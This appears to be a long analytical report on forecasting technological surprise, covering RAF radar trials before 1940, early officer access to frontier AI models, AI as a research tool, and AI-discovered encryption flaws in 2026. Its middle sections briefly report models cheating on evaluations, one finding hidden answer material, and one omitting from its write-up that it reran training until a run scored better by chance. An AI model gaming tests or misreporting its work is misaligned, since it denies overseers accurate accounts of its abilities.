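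Late information could still ruin an interception. If the same bomber turned 30 degrees and the controller did not find out for two minutes, it would be about three and a half miles from where he expected it, which is more than the three miles the team was aiming for. Controllers therefore wanted a new plot of each raid every minute, according to a report on the 1937 exercise, quoted in DeGering's *Radar Contact*.

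Finally, the controller gave the leader of the fighters a course and height by radio, along with the enemy's position and numbers. When the leader saw the enemy, he called "Tally ho!" and took charge of the attack. Afterwards, the controller guided the fighters home.

Trials and exercises exposed several faults well before the Battle of Britain, the German air campaign that began in July 1940.

| Fault | When it came up | What the RAF did |
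|---|---|---|
| Errors grew when bombers kept turning | September 1936 | Tracked aircraft by taking bearings on their radio signals |
| The equipment for taking those bearings had flaws | By April 1937 | Changed the system |
| Stations disagreed about positions | August 1937 | Set up a filter room |
| Foreign broadcasts drowned out the radio orders | 1937 | Avoided some frequencies; introduced better radios from late 1940 |
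| Controllers could not tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones | 1937 | Fitted fighters with identifying transmitters, widely available in 1940 |

### How well it worked by day and by night

Popular accounts often state that an interception rate of 30% to 50% was considered excellent before the war, and that the average during the Battle of Britain was about 90%. The 90% figure traces back to a 1941 British government publication, and the government had good reason to impress the public at the time. The improvement was probably large, but much of it also came from the radar stations and years of practice.

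The system still produced errors in 1940. On 15 August, inexperienced radar operators in the north estimated a raid at about 30 aircraft, and the few fighters sent to meet it found more than 100. Low-flying aircraft could escape detection by the original stations, so the RAF had begun adding a second type of radar in 1939, according to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*.

Night attacks were a much bigger problem, and the scientists had foreseen it. In February 1936 Watson-Watt predicted that successful radar would drive an enemy to attack in darkness or cloud. According to Purbeck Radar, the trials convinced Tizard that fighters could intercept mass raids by day but not by night. Yet in April 1937 the RAF was still reluctant to hold night trials because they were harder. When German bombers switched to night attacks in 1940, the defences were largely ineffective. According to a despatch from the head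 of Fighter Command in The Gazette, the official government journal, the information was accurate enough for interception by day but not by night. Fighters with their own radar, guided by a new kind of ground station, became effective only in 1941. Developing this equipment took almost all of the five years after Watson-Watt's prediction, though earlier night trials might have saved some of that time.

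### What the German airships missed

Germany also had working radar. *First Airborne Elint Collection?*, a US National Security Agency article, calls the German sets "rather crude", but their wavelengths were much shorter than those of the British stations, which allowed smaller aerials and narrower beams. In 1940 Germany had no system for directing fighters comparable to Britain's. A likely reason is that the Luftwaffe, the German air force, expected to fight mostly over other countries and had less need for one. The German armed forces also had no equivalent of the British scientists who studied how the RAF fought. The Air Ministry attributes this to Nazi ideology, which it says made collaboration with scientists impossible. That is too strong, since the German army worked closely with chemists on nerve agents.

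The British could not hide their radar masts, some of which were 350 feet tall. Most German intelligence officers thought the masts were for communications. General Wolfgang Martini, the head of Luftwaffe signals, suspected radar and proposed sending an airship, which could stay in one place long enough to record the signals. The *Graf Zeppelin* flew along the English coast in late May 1939 and again in early August.

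British radar tracked both airship flights. In May the airship radioed a position that was nine miles off, which amused listeners at Fighter Command because the crew were over England without knowing it. On the second flight the echo was so large that it looked at first like 50 to 100 aircraft travelling at only 60 miles an hour, according to Bournemouth University's *The prototype CH system*. The Germans took the crackling they heard for interference and reported no evidence of working radar.

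*Zeppelin Chain Home 1939* (2013), a blog post, gives two conflicting explanations for the failure. Martini said after the war that the scientists on board had received signals but thought they were unrelated to radar, because German sets used much higher frequencies. Breuning, who took part in the flights, wrote that Martini's own radio tests had swamped the receivers in exactly the band the British were using. Each man blamed somebody else. If Martini's account is true, the failure was a clear case of mirror-imaging, since the scientists expected British radar to resemble their own.

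After France fell in June 1940, Martini's staff could listen from across the Channel, and they confirmed that Britain had radar. They still did not understand how the RAF used the information. According to DeGering, the Germans thought that local radio stations, not a national network, were directing the fighters. Adolf Galland, a leading German fighter pilot, called British radar and fighter control "a surprise, and a very bitter one". The masts were visible for miles, but an analyst who had correctly identified them in 1939 could still have badly underestimated the defences, because the filter room and the controllers' training were out of sight.

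### How far the case supports joint trials

The RAF gained about 11 months by starting the trials in August 1936 instead of waiting for the radar station it hoped to have for Biggin Hill in July 1937. If it had waited until the coastal chain began a continuous watch in April 1939, it would have had only 15 months to learn how to use radar before the Battle of Britain.

Scientists and airmen also noticed different things. The scientists at Bawdsey found that airmen who had watched the screens for two or three hours a day over six months could read them better than the scientists could. The Air Ministry thought that the RAF's technical officers cared more about the equipment than about how it would change warfare, and that civilian scientists could judge those changes better. In 1939 Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, asked for a team of the scientists to stay permanently at his headquarters.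 Their work became known as operational research, the scientific study of how forces operate.

According to an RAF history quoted by Campbell, it is doubtful that Fighter Command could have been ready without Biggin Hill. The Air Ministry credits the trials with the technique that "won the Battle of Britain". Both judgements come from the service that ran the trials and may give them too much credit. Wood notes that Major-General Edward Ashmore had organised London's air defences in 1918 with gridded maps, counters and standard reporting procedures. Britain also had a corps of trained observers from 1925. The trials fitted radar into an organisation that already knew how to track raids on a map, an advantage that a country starting from nothing would not have had.

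Present-day programmes that give officers early access to AI models rely on a similar argument, but radar was an unusually favourable case. Everyone on the Tizard Committee knew what the threat was, and the new technology was Britain's own. The team at Biggin Hill could simulate radar plots because Watson-Watt's scientists could tell it roughly what radar would provide. Nobody would have known what to simulate for a rival's secret discovery. The trials also had a clear test of success, which was whether the fighter reached the bomber. One success under these conditions is good evidence that joint trials can find uses and faults early in a technology a country already has, but not that they can reveal someone else's discovery.

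## Giving officers and scientists early access to frontier AI models

At Biggin Hill the RAF practised with radar, which Britain was already building. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, differs from radar because it can do research itself. If rivals have models nearly as good, a discovery that a model makes in an American laboratory could also be made in a foreign one. Some people who work on AI and defence therefore want officers and scientists to use the newest models early and intensively. They hope officers will learn what to expect of AI and scientists will find out what an enemy might gain from it.

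### The "visceral belief gap"

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews with senior American national security figures for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper. One expert told them the problem was not a lack of information but a "visceral belief gap." Pruet and colleagues concluded that better briefings would be only part of the answer, and that decision-makers and operators (the members of the armed forces who use equipment in the field) also need places to experiment and train safely with AI for their own purposes.

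Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, said that leaders hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Someone who has spent a week giving a model problems from their own job can judge such claims much better. Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, compared AI to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. He thinks AI's effect on the armed forces depends mostly on how well they absorb it.

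The proposal aims to stop leaders from dismissing correct estimates, as Betts found some do. It would not prevent every misjudgement, since no amount of practice with satellites would have helped Eisenhower predict how the public would react to Sputnik.

The evidence for early access is thin. The paper thanks 18 people for speaking to its authors, mostly former senior officials and heads of laboratories and research institutes. One is OpenAI's own chief economist, and none is identified as a serving officer. Their opinions are useful, but they do not show that practice with a model improves decisions. OpenAI would also gain if governments used its models more.

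Personal experience can also mislead. An officer who watches a model fail at a simple task may decide that AI is overrated and still think so after a better model comes out. Anyone who runs such sessions would have to repeat them with each new generation of models.

### Finding out by trying

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) make a more ambitious argument in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Pruet co-wrote both papers, each with different colleagues, so they are not independent.

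For decades, they argue, American scientists could use their own work as a guide to what foreign scientists might achieve, because everyone relied on the same science and faced the same limits of talent and time. AI may make that guide unreliable, because it can explore routes that nobody has thought of. No theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) would discover if set to work on a supercomputer, and they write that "without trying ourselves it is not possible to know."

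They support this with cases in which AI broke a long trend. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of structure predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that pace, it would have taken until the 2070s to match the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold reached within a few years. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 new stable crystal structures a year when an AI system proposed nearly 400,000, or about 160 years' worth.

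These cases are good evidence against projecting old trends forward. But both results were computational, and someone still has to make a predicted crystal before it can go into armour or a stealth coating. AI shortened the discovery stage far more than the later stages on the path to military use.

Generous and colleagues propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science", with enough computing power for agents to generate and test ideas for new threats on a large scale. They hope it would give warning after a powerful model is created but before it spreads to everyone else. They also guess that adversaries are already using agents to work through tens of thousands of military ideas a week, or soon will be, but they offer no evidence for this. In November 2025, they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

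Pruet and colleagues give another reason for a state to run its own AI searches. AI agents in a small data centre might make a discovery while leaving almost none of the early indicators that a university team would. Running a similar search could partly make up for the missing early indicators, and the later ones would remain.

### The price of a long shot

The Los Alamos paper gives the example of half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, looking for a new way to factorise large numbers. Much encrypted communication is secure only because this problem is hard. An efficient team might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of $1.44 million, which Generous and colleagues round to perhaps a million. By their estimate, AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, which is 30 cents per idea if the total is $300.

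Let the team's idea cost *C* and have a chance *P* of working, and let a machine's idea cost *c* and have a chance *p*. The machine produces more successes per dollar if:

*p ÷ c > P ÷ C*, or *p > P × c ÷ C*

Here *c* ÷ *C* is 0.30 ÷ 1,000,000, or about one in 3.3 million. If the team's idea has a one-in-ten chance of working, the machine breaks even when one in 33 million of its ideas works, so it can be very bad at mathematics and still be better value than the team.

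The figure of 30 cents includes testing, which is very cheap for factorising because anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors together. Most military ideas are harder to test. If each idea needs a further check that costs *v*, whoever thought of it, the condition becomes:

*p > P × (c + v) ÷ (C + v)*

The table keeps the team's chance at one in ten. The prices of the checks are illustrative.

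| Extra check on each idea | Cost of the check | Machine breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1 success in 33 million |
| A longer computer run | $10 | 1 in 970,000 |
| A day of a specialist's time | $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A laboratory experiment | $100,000 | 1 in 110 |
| A full field trial | $10 million | 1 in 11 |

In the last row, the AI model's ideas have to be nearly as good as the experts', because almost all the money is spent on trials and very little on generating ideas. A cheap source of ideas is valuable only if bad ideas can also be ruled out at low cost.

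The paper counts shaped charges, which focus the force of an explosion, and new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among the problems that are cheap to check. These are less convincing examples than factorising. A simulation may cost a few dollars, but it includes only the physics its programmers put in, so the navy would still want to see the method work at sea.

A cheap check also has to be very accurate. If one in 33 million AI-generated ideas is good and a simulation wrongly approves one bad idea in a million, about 33 bad ideas will pass for every good one. Someone then has to pay for expensive trials to tell them apart.

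The formula has two other weaknesses. It treats each attempt as independent, but a thousand ideas from one model may be variations on the same few. And the model's true chance of success could be zero. After *n* independent failures, a statistician can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below about 3 ÷ *n*. A thousand failures would rule out only chances above about one in 330. Showing that the chance was below one in 33 million would take 100 million failures, which would cost $30 million at 30 cents each.

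The strongest reason for the scale that Generous and colleagues want is that a small trial that finds nothing offers almost no reassurance. A rival that made ten times as many attempts might still find something the Americans had missed. A large trial is affordable where checks are inexpensive.

The price of some checks is falling quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI finds errors in studies of public policy. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. In July 2026 a model reached 99% in tests with a single error to find. The lowest price of finding half the errors had fallen about 90-fold in a year. Progress like this could move some problems up the table, especially in mathematics and software. It would help less with a new sensor, because a paper can contain no errors and still describe a device that fails in bad weather.

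### What models can do as researchers

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models choose experiments, one part of what scientists call research taste. They wrote eight problems in AI research. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one every time, carried them out. Each run could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, 24 in all, and the best human attempt set the standard. The main score was:

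*compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed ÷ chip time the model needed to reach the same result*

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. A second measure, which compared final results and ignored chip time, doubled only about every 15 months. The models' speed in reaching a good answer was improving much faster than the quality of their final answers.

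The experts cost about 32 times as much as the model. This ratio is far smaller than the 3.3 million in the factorising example because each run was a series of real experiments. Forty hours of chip time alone cost $100, about a third of the model's bill.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had a model sort 540 final submissions by how far each departed from published work, and it judged that no component was new in those or in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anybody to invent something, so these results do not show that machines cannot invent. Roughly 2,100 attempts without a success are also too few to rule out a success rate of one in a thousand,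 let alone one in 33 million.

On four of the problems they hid the scoring method, so the model had to decide for itself what counted as progress. The multiplier of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the experts did not attempt this harder version. The test is still relevant to defence, where researchers looking for a new way to defeat a radar have no running score to guide them.

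In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) directly tested whether AI models can invent. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to devise a new way of training AI, and compared the results with a recent method developed by humans that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 made no real improvement.

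Both models then repeated almost identical training runs until one run scored better by chance. Sol left this out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned it only briefly. Two newer models whose training data probably included the human method still failed to match it, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

Other tests of open-ended work had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents tackled the central question of an unpublished paper, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas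 and settle for their first attempt.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's research programmes, shows how much depends on checking results. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to train faults such as deception out of models. Public tests for these faults already existed, so the agents could score each attempt automatically. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, though the researchers had at most eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

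Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two research proposals was better, a judgment that can't be checked automatically. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time.

Models can also cheat on automatic checks. When the testing organisation METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, Sol found hidden material that gave away the expected answer. A laboratory that ran 100 million attempts with a flawed test might collect thousands of ways of fooling it. Careful design helps, and Jaffe and Sherburn's auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest models.

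People who have to check AI models' work could soon have too much to check. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports on a study with the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. The researchers assessed 135 papers written by AI and found integrity defects in 114. None met every criterion the scientists had set.

A defence laboratory with limited money should therefore begin with mathematics, cryptography and software, where results can be checked cheaply and exactly. The weaknesses in encryption that two AI companies reported in December 2026 came from this area. The case for searching on a huge scale is much weaker in fields such as materials and sensors, at least until laboratories can test physical samples as cheaply as computers test code.

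### What armies and laboratories do now

*Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise* (2026), a chapter of the National Academies' report on preventing surprise, describes two existing US Army programmes that are supposed to bring soldiers and scientists together to think about technology in 2040. Neither depends on AI, but they show what tends to go wrong with such meetings.

The Futures Studies Program (FSP) develops the Army's ideas about how it will fight, and the Focused Excursions (FE) are quarterly war games meant to supply the science for those ideas. The Army set them up so that soldiers and technical experts could work together, but the programmes became disconnected. Different commands run them, and FSP meetings usually have a higher classification than FE ones. Scientists seldom see the reports. Both programmes exclude people from companies and universities.

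The scenarios for the FE generally come from senior commanders. Scientists can answer the questions they receive, but a chemist who has noticed a strange result has no obvious way to put it on the agenda. The National Academies committee found "no substantive evidence of integration" between the Army's scientists and its planning for the future. It recommended embedding scientists, operators and decision-makers in one another's planning and research.

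The committee also could not tell whether the Army measures what scientists contribute to the FSP. The Army runs a more open effort, the Mad Scientist Initiative, which publishes its work and brings in outsiders, but it has very few staff and no way to turn its ideas into projects.

In February 2025, about 1,000 scientists at nine of the Energy Department's national laboratories tried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on problems from their own fields, in a one-day "AI Jam" with the two companies. A day is long enough to change a sceptic's mind, but too short to show whether a model can produce a new result in a field where one experiment takes weeks. Nine months later, Generous and colleagues wrote that there was still little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defence purposes, which they blamed on a lack of suitable computers and slow procurement.

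The Pentagon has chosen to give many people access. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models to about three million military and civilian staff. It advertised the service for research, formatting documents and analysing video.

Such wide access may close part of the belief gap, since officers who use AI every day will find it hard to dismiss. But an officer who uses a model to tidy a memo learns very little about whether it could help a rival find a submarine. To learn that, the Pentagon would need a much smaller group with hard technical problems to test the model on, plenty of computing time, and specialists who can tell whether its answers are right.

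### Companies decide who gets access

Private companies own the frontier models, and they decide who may test a model, when, and with which safeguards switched on.

OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards and let its testers read the model's unedited reasoning. However, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. METR disclosed these terms at the top of its summary. A government that relies on such summaries cannot know what a company asked the testers to leave out, though the approval requirement does not mean that OpenAI changed the findings.

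A customer as large as the Pentagon can lose access too. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. A technology warning team that had built its work around Anthropic's models would have had to start again with another supplier, even though the dispute had nothing to do with technology warning.

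A government could protect itself by keeping several suppliers, or by running models whose weights anyone can download. A contract dispute can't cut off access to downloadable models, but they are usually less capable than the best commercial ones. A slightly older model may be good enough for learning what a rival can do this year, but testers need access to models that companies have not yet released to learn what is coming.

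### Present models and the next ones

Testing shows what a model can do now, but a warning has to be about what future models could do. Pruet and colleagues concede this when discussing how AI might uncover secrets, writing that a look back at existing models is "not very useful on its own."

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has shown how quickly a result can go out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had assessed in June, never broke into it.

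The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target. Even so, by the end of the year the April result was a badly outdated measure of what AI could do.

The April result was more valuable as an indicator. It showed that models could now complete a whole attack on an easy target, and gave network defenders reason to expect that harder targets would follow. Defenders who acted on it had almost eight months, which is enough time to replace vulnerable software but far too little to redesign a weapon.

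How quickly a test result goes out of date depends on what the test measures. Suppose a report takes six months to reach a minister. At the rate Jaffe and Sherburn found for chip time, the best models would by then be four times as efficient as those in the report, but their final results would be only about a third better. The slower measure is more useful to an official who wants to know whether AI can do something new, and the faster one to an official worried about the cost and speed of a familiar task.

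Repeating the same test on each new model would give officials a trend to extrapolate, which is more useful than a single score, but this is becoming difficult. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A test that every model passes no longer shows progress, and a harder one takes time to build.

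The lead time also depends on how far behind the rival is. If foreign models trail American ones by six months, a discovery made with an American model on the day it is finished gives about six months' warning before others could make the same discovery with theirs. Generous and colleagues call this window critical but admit that it is short. The window disappears if the rival's models are level or ahead, or if the rival steals the American model.

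### Asking a rival's questions

The Los Alamos argument, that scientists should stop treating their own ideas as the limit of what is possible, is partly an answer to mirror-imaging. But people still choose the problems that the agents work on, and American scientists will naturally ask about the weapons they would build and the weaknesses they already worry about. If those are the wrong questions, the scientists could get a hundred million answers and still be as exposed as before, though perhaps more confident.

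Operators could help here because a submariner or a radar officer knows which small change in the enemy's equipment would cause the most trouble, and may never have had a reason to tell a physicist. An exercise could also have a team work under a rival's constraints, as Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest for red teams. The team could even use a Chinese model, since DeepSeek has released models that anyone can download. It would still have to guess at the rival's aims and any secret research.

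A defence ministry could find out fairly cheaply whether hands-on access improves judgement. It could choose 200 officers, assign half of them at random to spend a month working on their own problems with a frontier model and a scientist, and give the rest a good written briefing. Both groups would then estimate the chance that the next model could do each of 50 specific tasks, and the ministry would score their estimates when that model came out. The scores should penalise overestimates as well as underestimates, because a month with a model whose answers sound fluent and confident might leave some officers expecting too much of it.

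## Encryption flaws and a missile programme that AI companies saw first in 2026

AI companies run their models before release and can read much of what customers ask the models to do, so they may see a new danger before any government does. This seems to have happened twice in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI found mathematical weaknesses in encryption while testing unreleased models, and Anthropic discovered that a group in Yemen was using its Claude models to write missile software.

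### How the encryption findings became public

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A powerful enough quantum computer could factorise large numbers and solve several other problems whose difficulty protects the internet. Nobody has built one yet, but NIST, the US standards agency, has issued post-quantum standards based on problems that even quantum computers should be unable to solve.

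On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to these standards. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026). On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months" and had promptly told the government.

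The companies are withholding the exact dates, so accounts of the earlier history depend on journalists' unnamed sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the first private talks between the companies and the Trump administration to the summer. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats later dates from The New York Times. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times had also linked the two companies to the NSA's warning before they confirmed it.

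| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | AI companies and officials begin private talks | VandeHei |
| October or earlier | Anthropic knows of the weakness | Tangermann |
| November | OpenAI reproduces it | Tangermann |
| 2 December | The NSA calls for a faster switch | Matishak and Martin |
| 3 December | The Financial Times names the two companies | Constantin |
| 5 December | The companies confirm the findings | Anthropic |
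| 7 December | The New York Times names the type of encryption | Tangermann |

The companies say they found the weaknesses separately, but the newspaper's sources say OpenAI replicated a weakness Anthropic already knew about. The difference matters for lead time. If two companies found the same flaw within months without any hint from each other, a capable foreign laboratory could probably find it too. OpenAI's success is weaker evidence of this if it had heard that there was something to find, because a flaw is much easier to search for when it is known to exist.

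Earlier that week, Anthropic had also published other research that weakened the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum encryption standards, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The method was no practical threat, but it left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. The companies say the findings they confirmed on 5 December are unrelated to this work and do not affect the new standards.

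### Two descriptions of the same threat

The three federal bodies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In its own notice that day, the NSA described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

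In the full sentence, which Otto quotes, the NSA described the discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", so it had two dangers in mind. It also addressed people who run classified and military networks, where secrets may have to be kept for decades. A weakness that a rival might exploit in ten years is serious for a message that names a spy, even though it is no emergency for a card payment.

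Few readers could have worked this out from the headlines. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) describes increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. The agencies were trying to speed up a slow task without causing a panic. A single text explaining who should worry, and how soon, would have served them better.

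### What remains undisclosed

The companies and the government have not officially named the affected algorithms or published the methods. Johnson points out that they have not said whether the weaknesses merely undermine some mathematical assumptions or break the encryption completely.

Cryptographers measure the strength of encryption by how many steps the best known attack needs. The table shows how long an attack would take on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

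| Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | about 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | about 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | about two weeks |

A discovery that reduced 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ would be a 270-million-fold improvement and a major mathematical result, but nobody could use it to read a message. The official statements are consistent with a result like that or with a more serious one that still takes too much computation to use today. VandeHei's sources favour the second reading, since they say the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

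The New York Times report concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, which is widely used to protect web browsing, banking and cryptocurrencies. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) adds that the flaw is in a weaker version of it. Outsiders cannot check any of this, whereas sceptics of polywater could test that claim with some glass tubes. The best independent support comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. Constantin quotes him as saying the discovery is new and valid.

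### Why stored messages use up lead time

A country can normally prepare its defence up until a rival fields a new weapon. Encryption is different because a rival can record encrypted messages now and read them years later. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. It had warned of the possibility, with quantum computers in mind, in *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (August 2023).

Suppose a rival becomes able to break the old encryption in year *B*, and a message has to stay secret for *x* years. The message is exposed if someone sent it after *B* − *x*. If the network switches to new encryption in year *M*, before the rival succeeds, then:

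*years of exposed messages = M − (B − x)*

If the answer is negative, nothing is exposed. The mathematician Michele Mosca popularised a version of this rule among people preparing for quantum computers. For illustration, the table assumes that the rival succeeds at the start of 2035 and has recorded everything.

| How long the message must stay secret | Switch in mid-2027 | Switch at the start of 2031 | Switch at the start of 2035 |
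|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | none | none | 2 years |
| 10 years | 2.5 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| 25 years | 17.5 years | 21 years | 25 years |

Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. American and British authorities are aiming for the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in some ways data is* (2026). Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 executive order gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with the most important systems due by 2030 or 2031. Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition.

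For information that must stay secret for 25 years, switching encryption in mid-2027 instead of 2031 prevents only a sixth of the exposure. The rival would already have recorded the rest, which can't be recovered even with warning. Either date is early enough for information that must stay secret for only two years.

Defenders can wait a little longer to replace digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. A forged signature is useful only while other computers still accept that kind of signature, so defenders have until the rival succeeds to make the change. This may be why the June order allows an extra year for signatures.

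Defenders were lucky that replacements existed. NIST had developed them against quantum computers, but they also helped against a threat from AI, which supports Danzig's case for preparations that work against more than one danger. Anthropic's other research is a reason not to rely completely on the new standards either. Organisations that can replace their encryption quickly will be safer than those that assume one switch is enough.

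### Earlier secret discoveries in cryptography

Governments and companies have hidden important discoveries in cryptography before. In 1970 James Ellis, at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, proposed that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in a single evening in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. GCHQ told its American partners but published nothing.

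In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea, now called public-key cryptography, in 1976. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced a method much like Cocks's. GCHQ did not acknowledge its own work until 1997. It had the idea more than six years before the Americans and a method about four years before them, but it made little use of either while computers were slow.

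IBM researchers kept another secret for longer. In 1974 they were designing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard. They knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, which studies how small changes to a message affect its scrambled version. They made the cipher resistant to the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, kept quiet about it. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith disclosed in 1994 that the company had already known of it.

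Outsiders had noticed in the 1970s that nobody would explain parts of the cipher's design, and many suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness there. They were right that something was being kept secret, but it was a feature that protected the cipher. Critics were also right that the cipher's key was too short.

The NSA appears to have known about differential cryptanalysis before IBM did, so an AI company that reports a weakness may be telling the agency something it already knows. According to VandeHei, however, the companies' progress in 2026 "spooked" the NSA.

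One of these secrets lasted about four years and the other about 16 before somebody else made the same discovery. Both examples leave out secrets that nobody has rediscovered, so the average secret may last longer. AI probably shortens the interval, because rivals with similar models can repeat the search.

### What a foreign state could have seen

Cocks needed no equipment, and he left nothing for a foreign agency to photograph. Mathematical discoveries were nearly invisible long before AI. A model in a data centre uses chips and electricity, but these reveal little about its work. Satellites can show how big a data centre is and roughly how much cooling it needs, but not what it is computing. If a company with 500,000 chips used 2,000 of them (0.4%) to look for flaws in encryption, the change would be far too small to stand out from ordinary changes in demand.

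Staff are a better source. A foreign analyst could watch for well-known cryptographers joining an AI company, though such companies also hire them to protect their own systems. Outside reviewers are another source, since each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic showed its research on the post-quantum standards to a group of independent cryptographers before publishing it. A spy among such reviewers would learn far more than satellite images could show.

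A hurried change of encryption is harder to hide. When a browser connects to a website, the two computers agree openly on which encryption to use, so anyone can check what a public site offers. If Anthropic and OpenAI had rushed to change the encryption on their own sites in October, a foreign analyst could have seen it.

In 2026, however, there were many innocent reasons to hurry to adopt post-quantum encryption. New equipment for American national security systems has to be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027, and Google had set itself a target of 2029 before the announcement. A general move to post-quantum encryption is therefore a weak indicator. It would be more revealing if a country suddenly dropped one encryption method but kept another that is just as vulnerable to quantum computers, since fear of quantum computers would not explain the choice. American analysts could watch Chinese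 banks and ministries for such changes.

### Whether a public warning helps rivals

The NSA's guidance of 2 December gave foreign cryptographers a similar clue. It listed encryption methods that the government has not approved, a few of which protect websites and cryptocurrencies, and told operators to track them down and stop using them. It also suggested that stronger versions of some established methods could serve as a stopgap. Matishak and Martin stress that the NSA did not say anyone had broken the methods on its list. A rival deciding where to search would still have started with that list, and by 7 December the newspapers had named elliptic curves.

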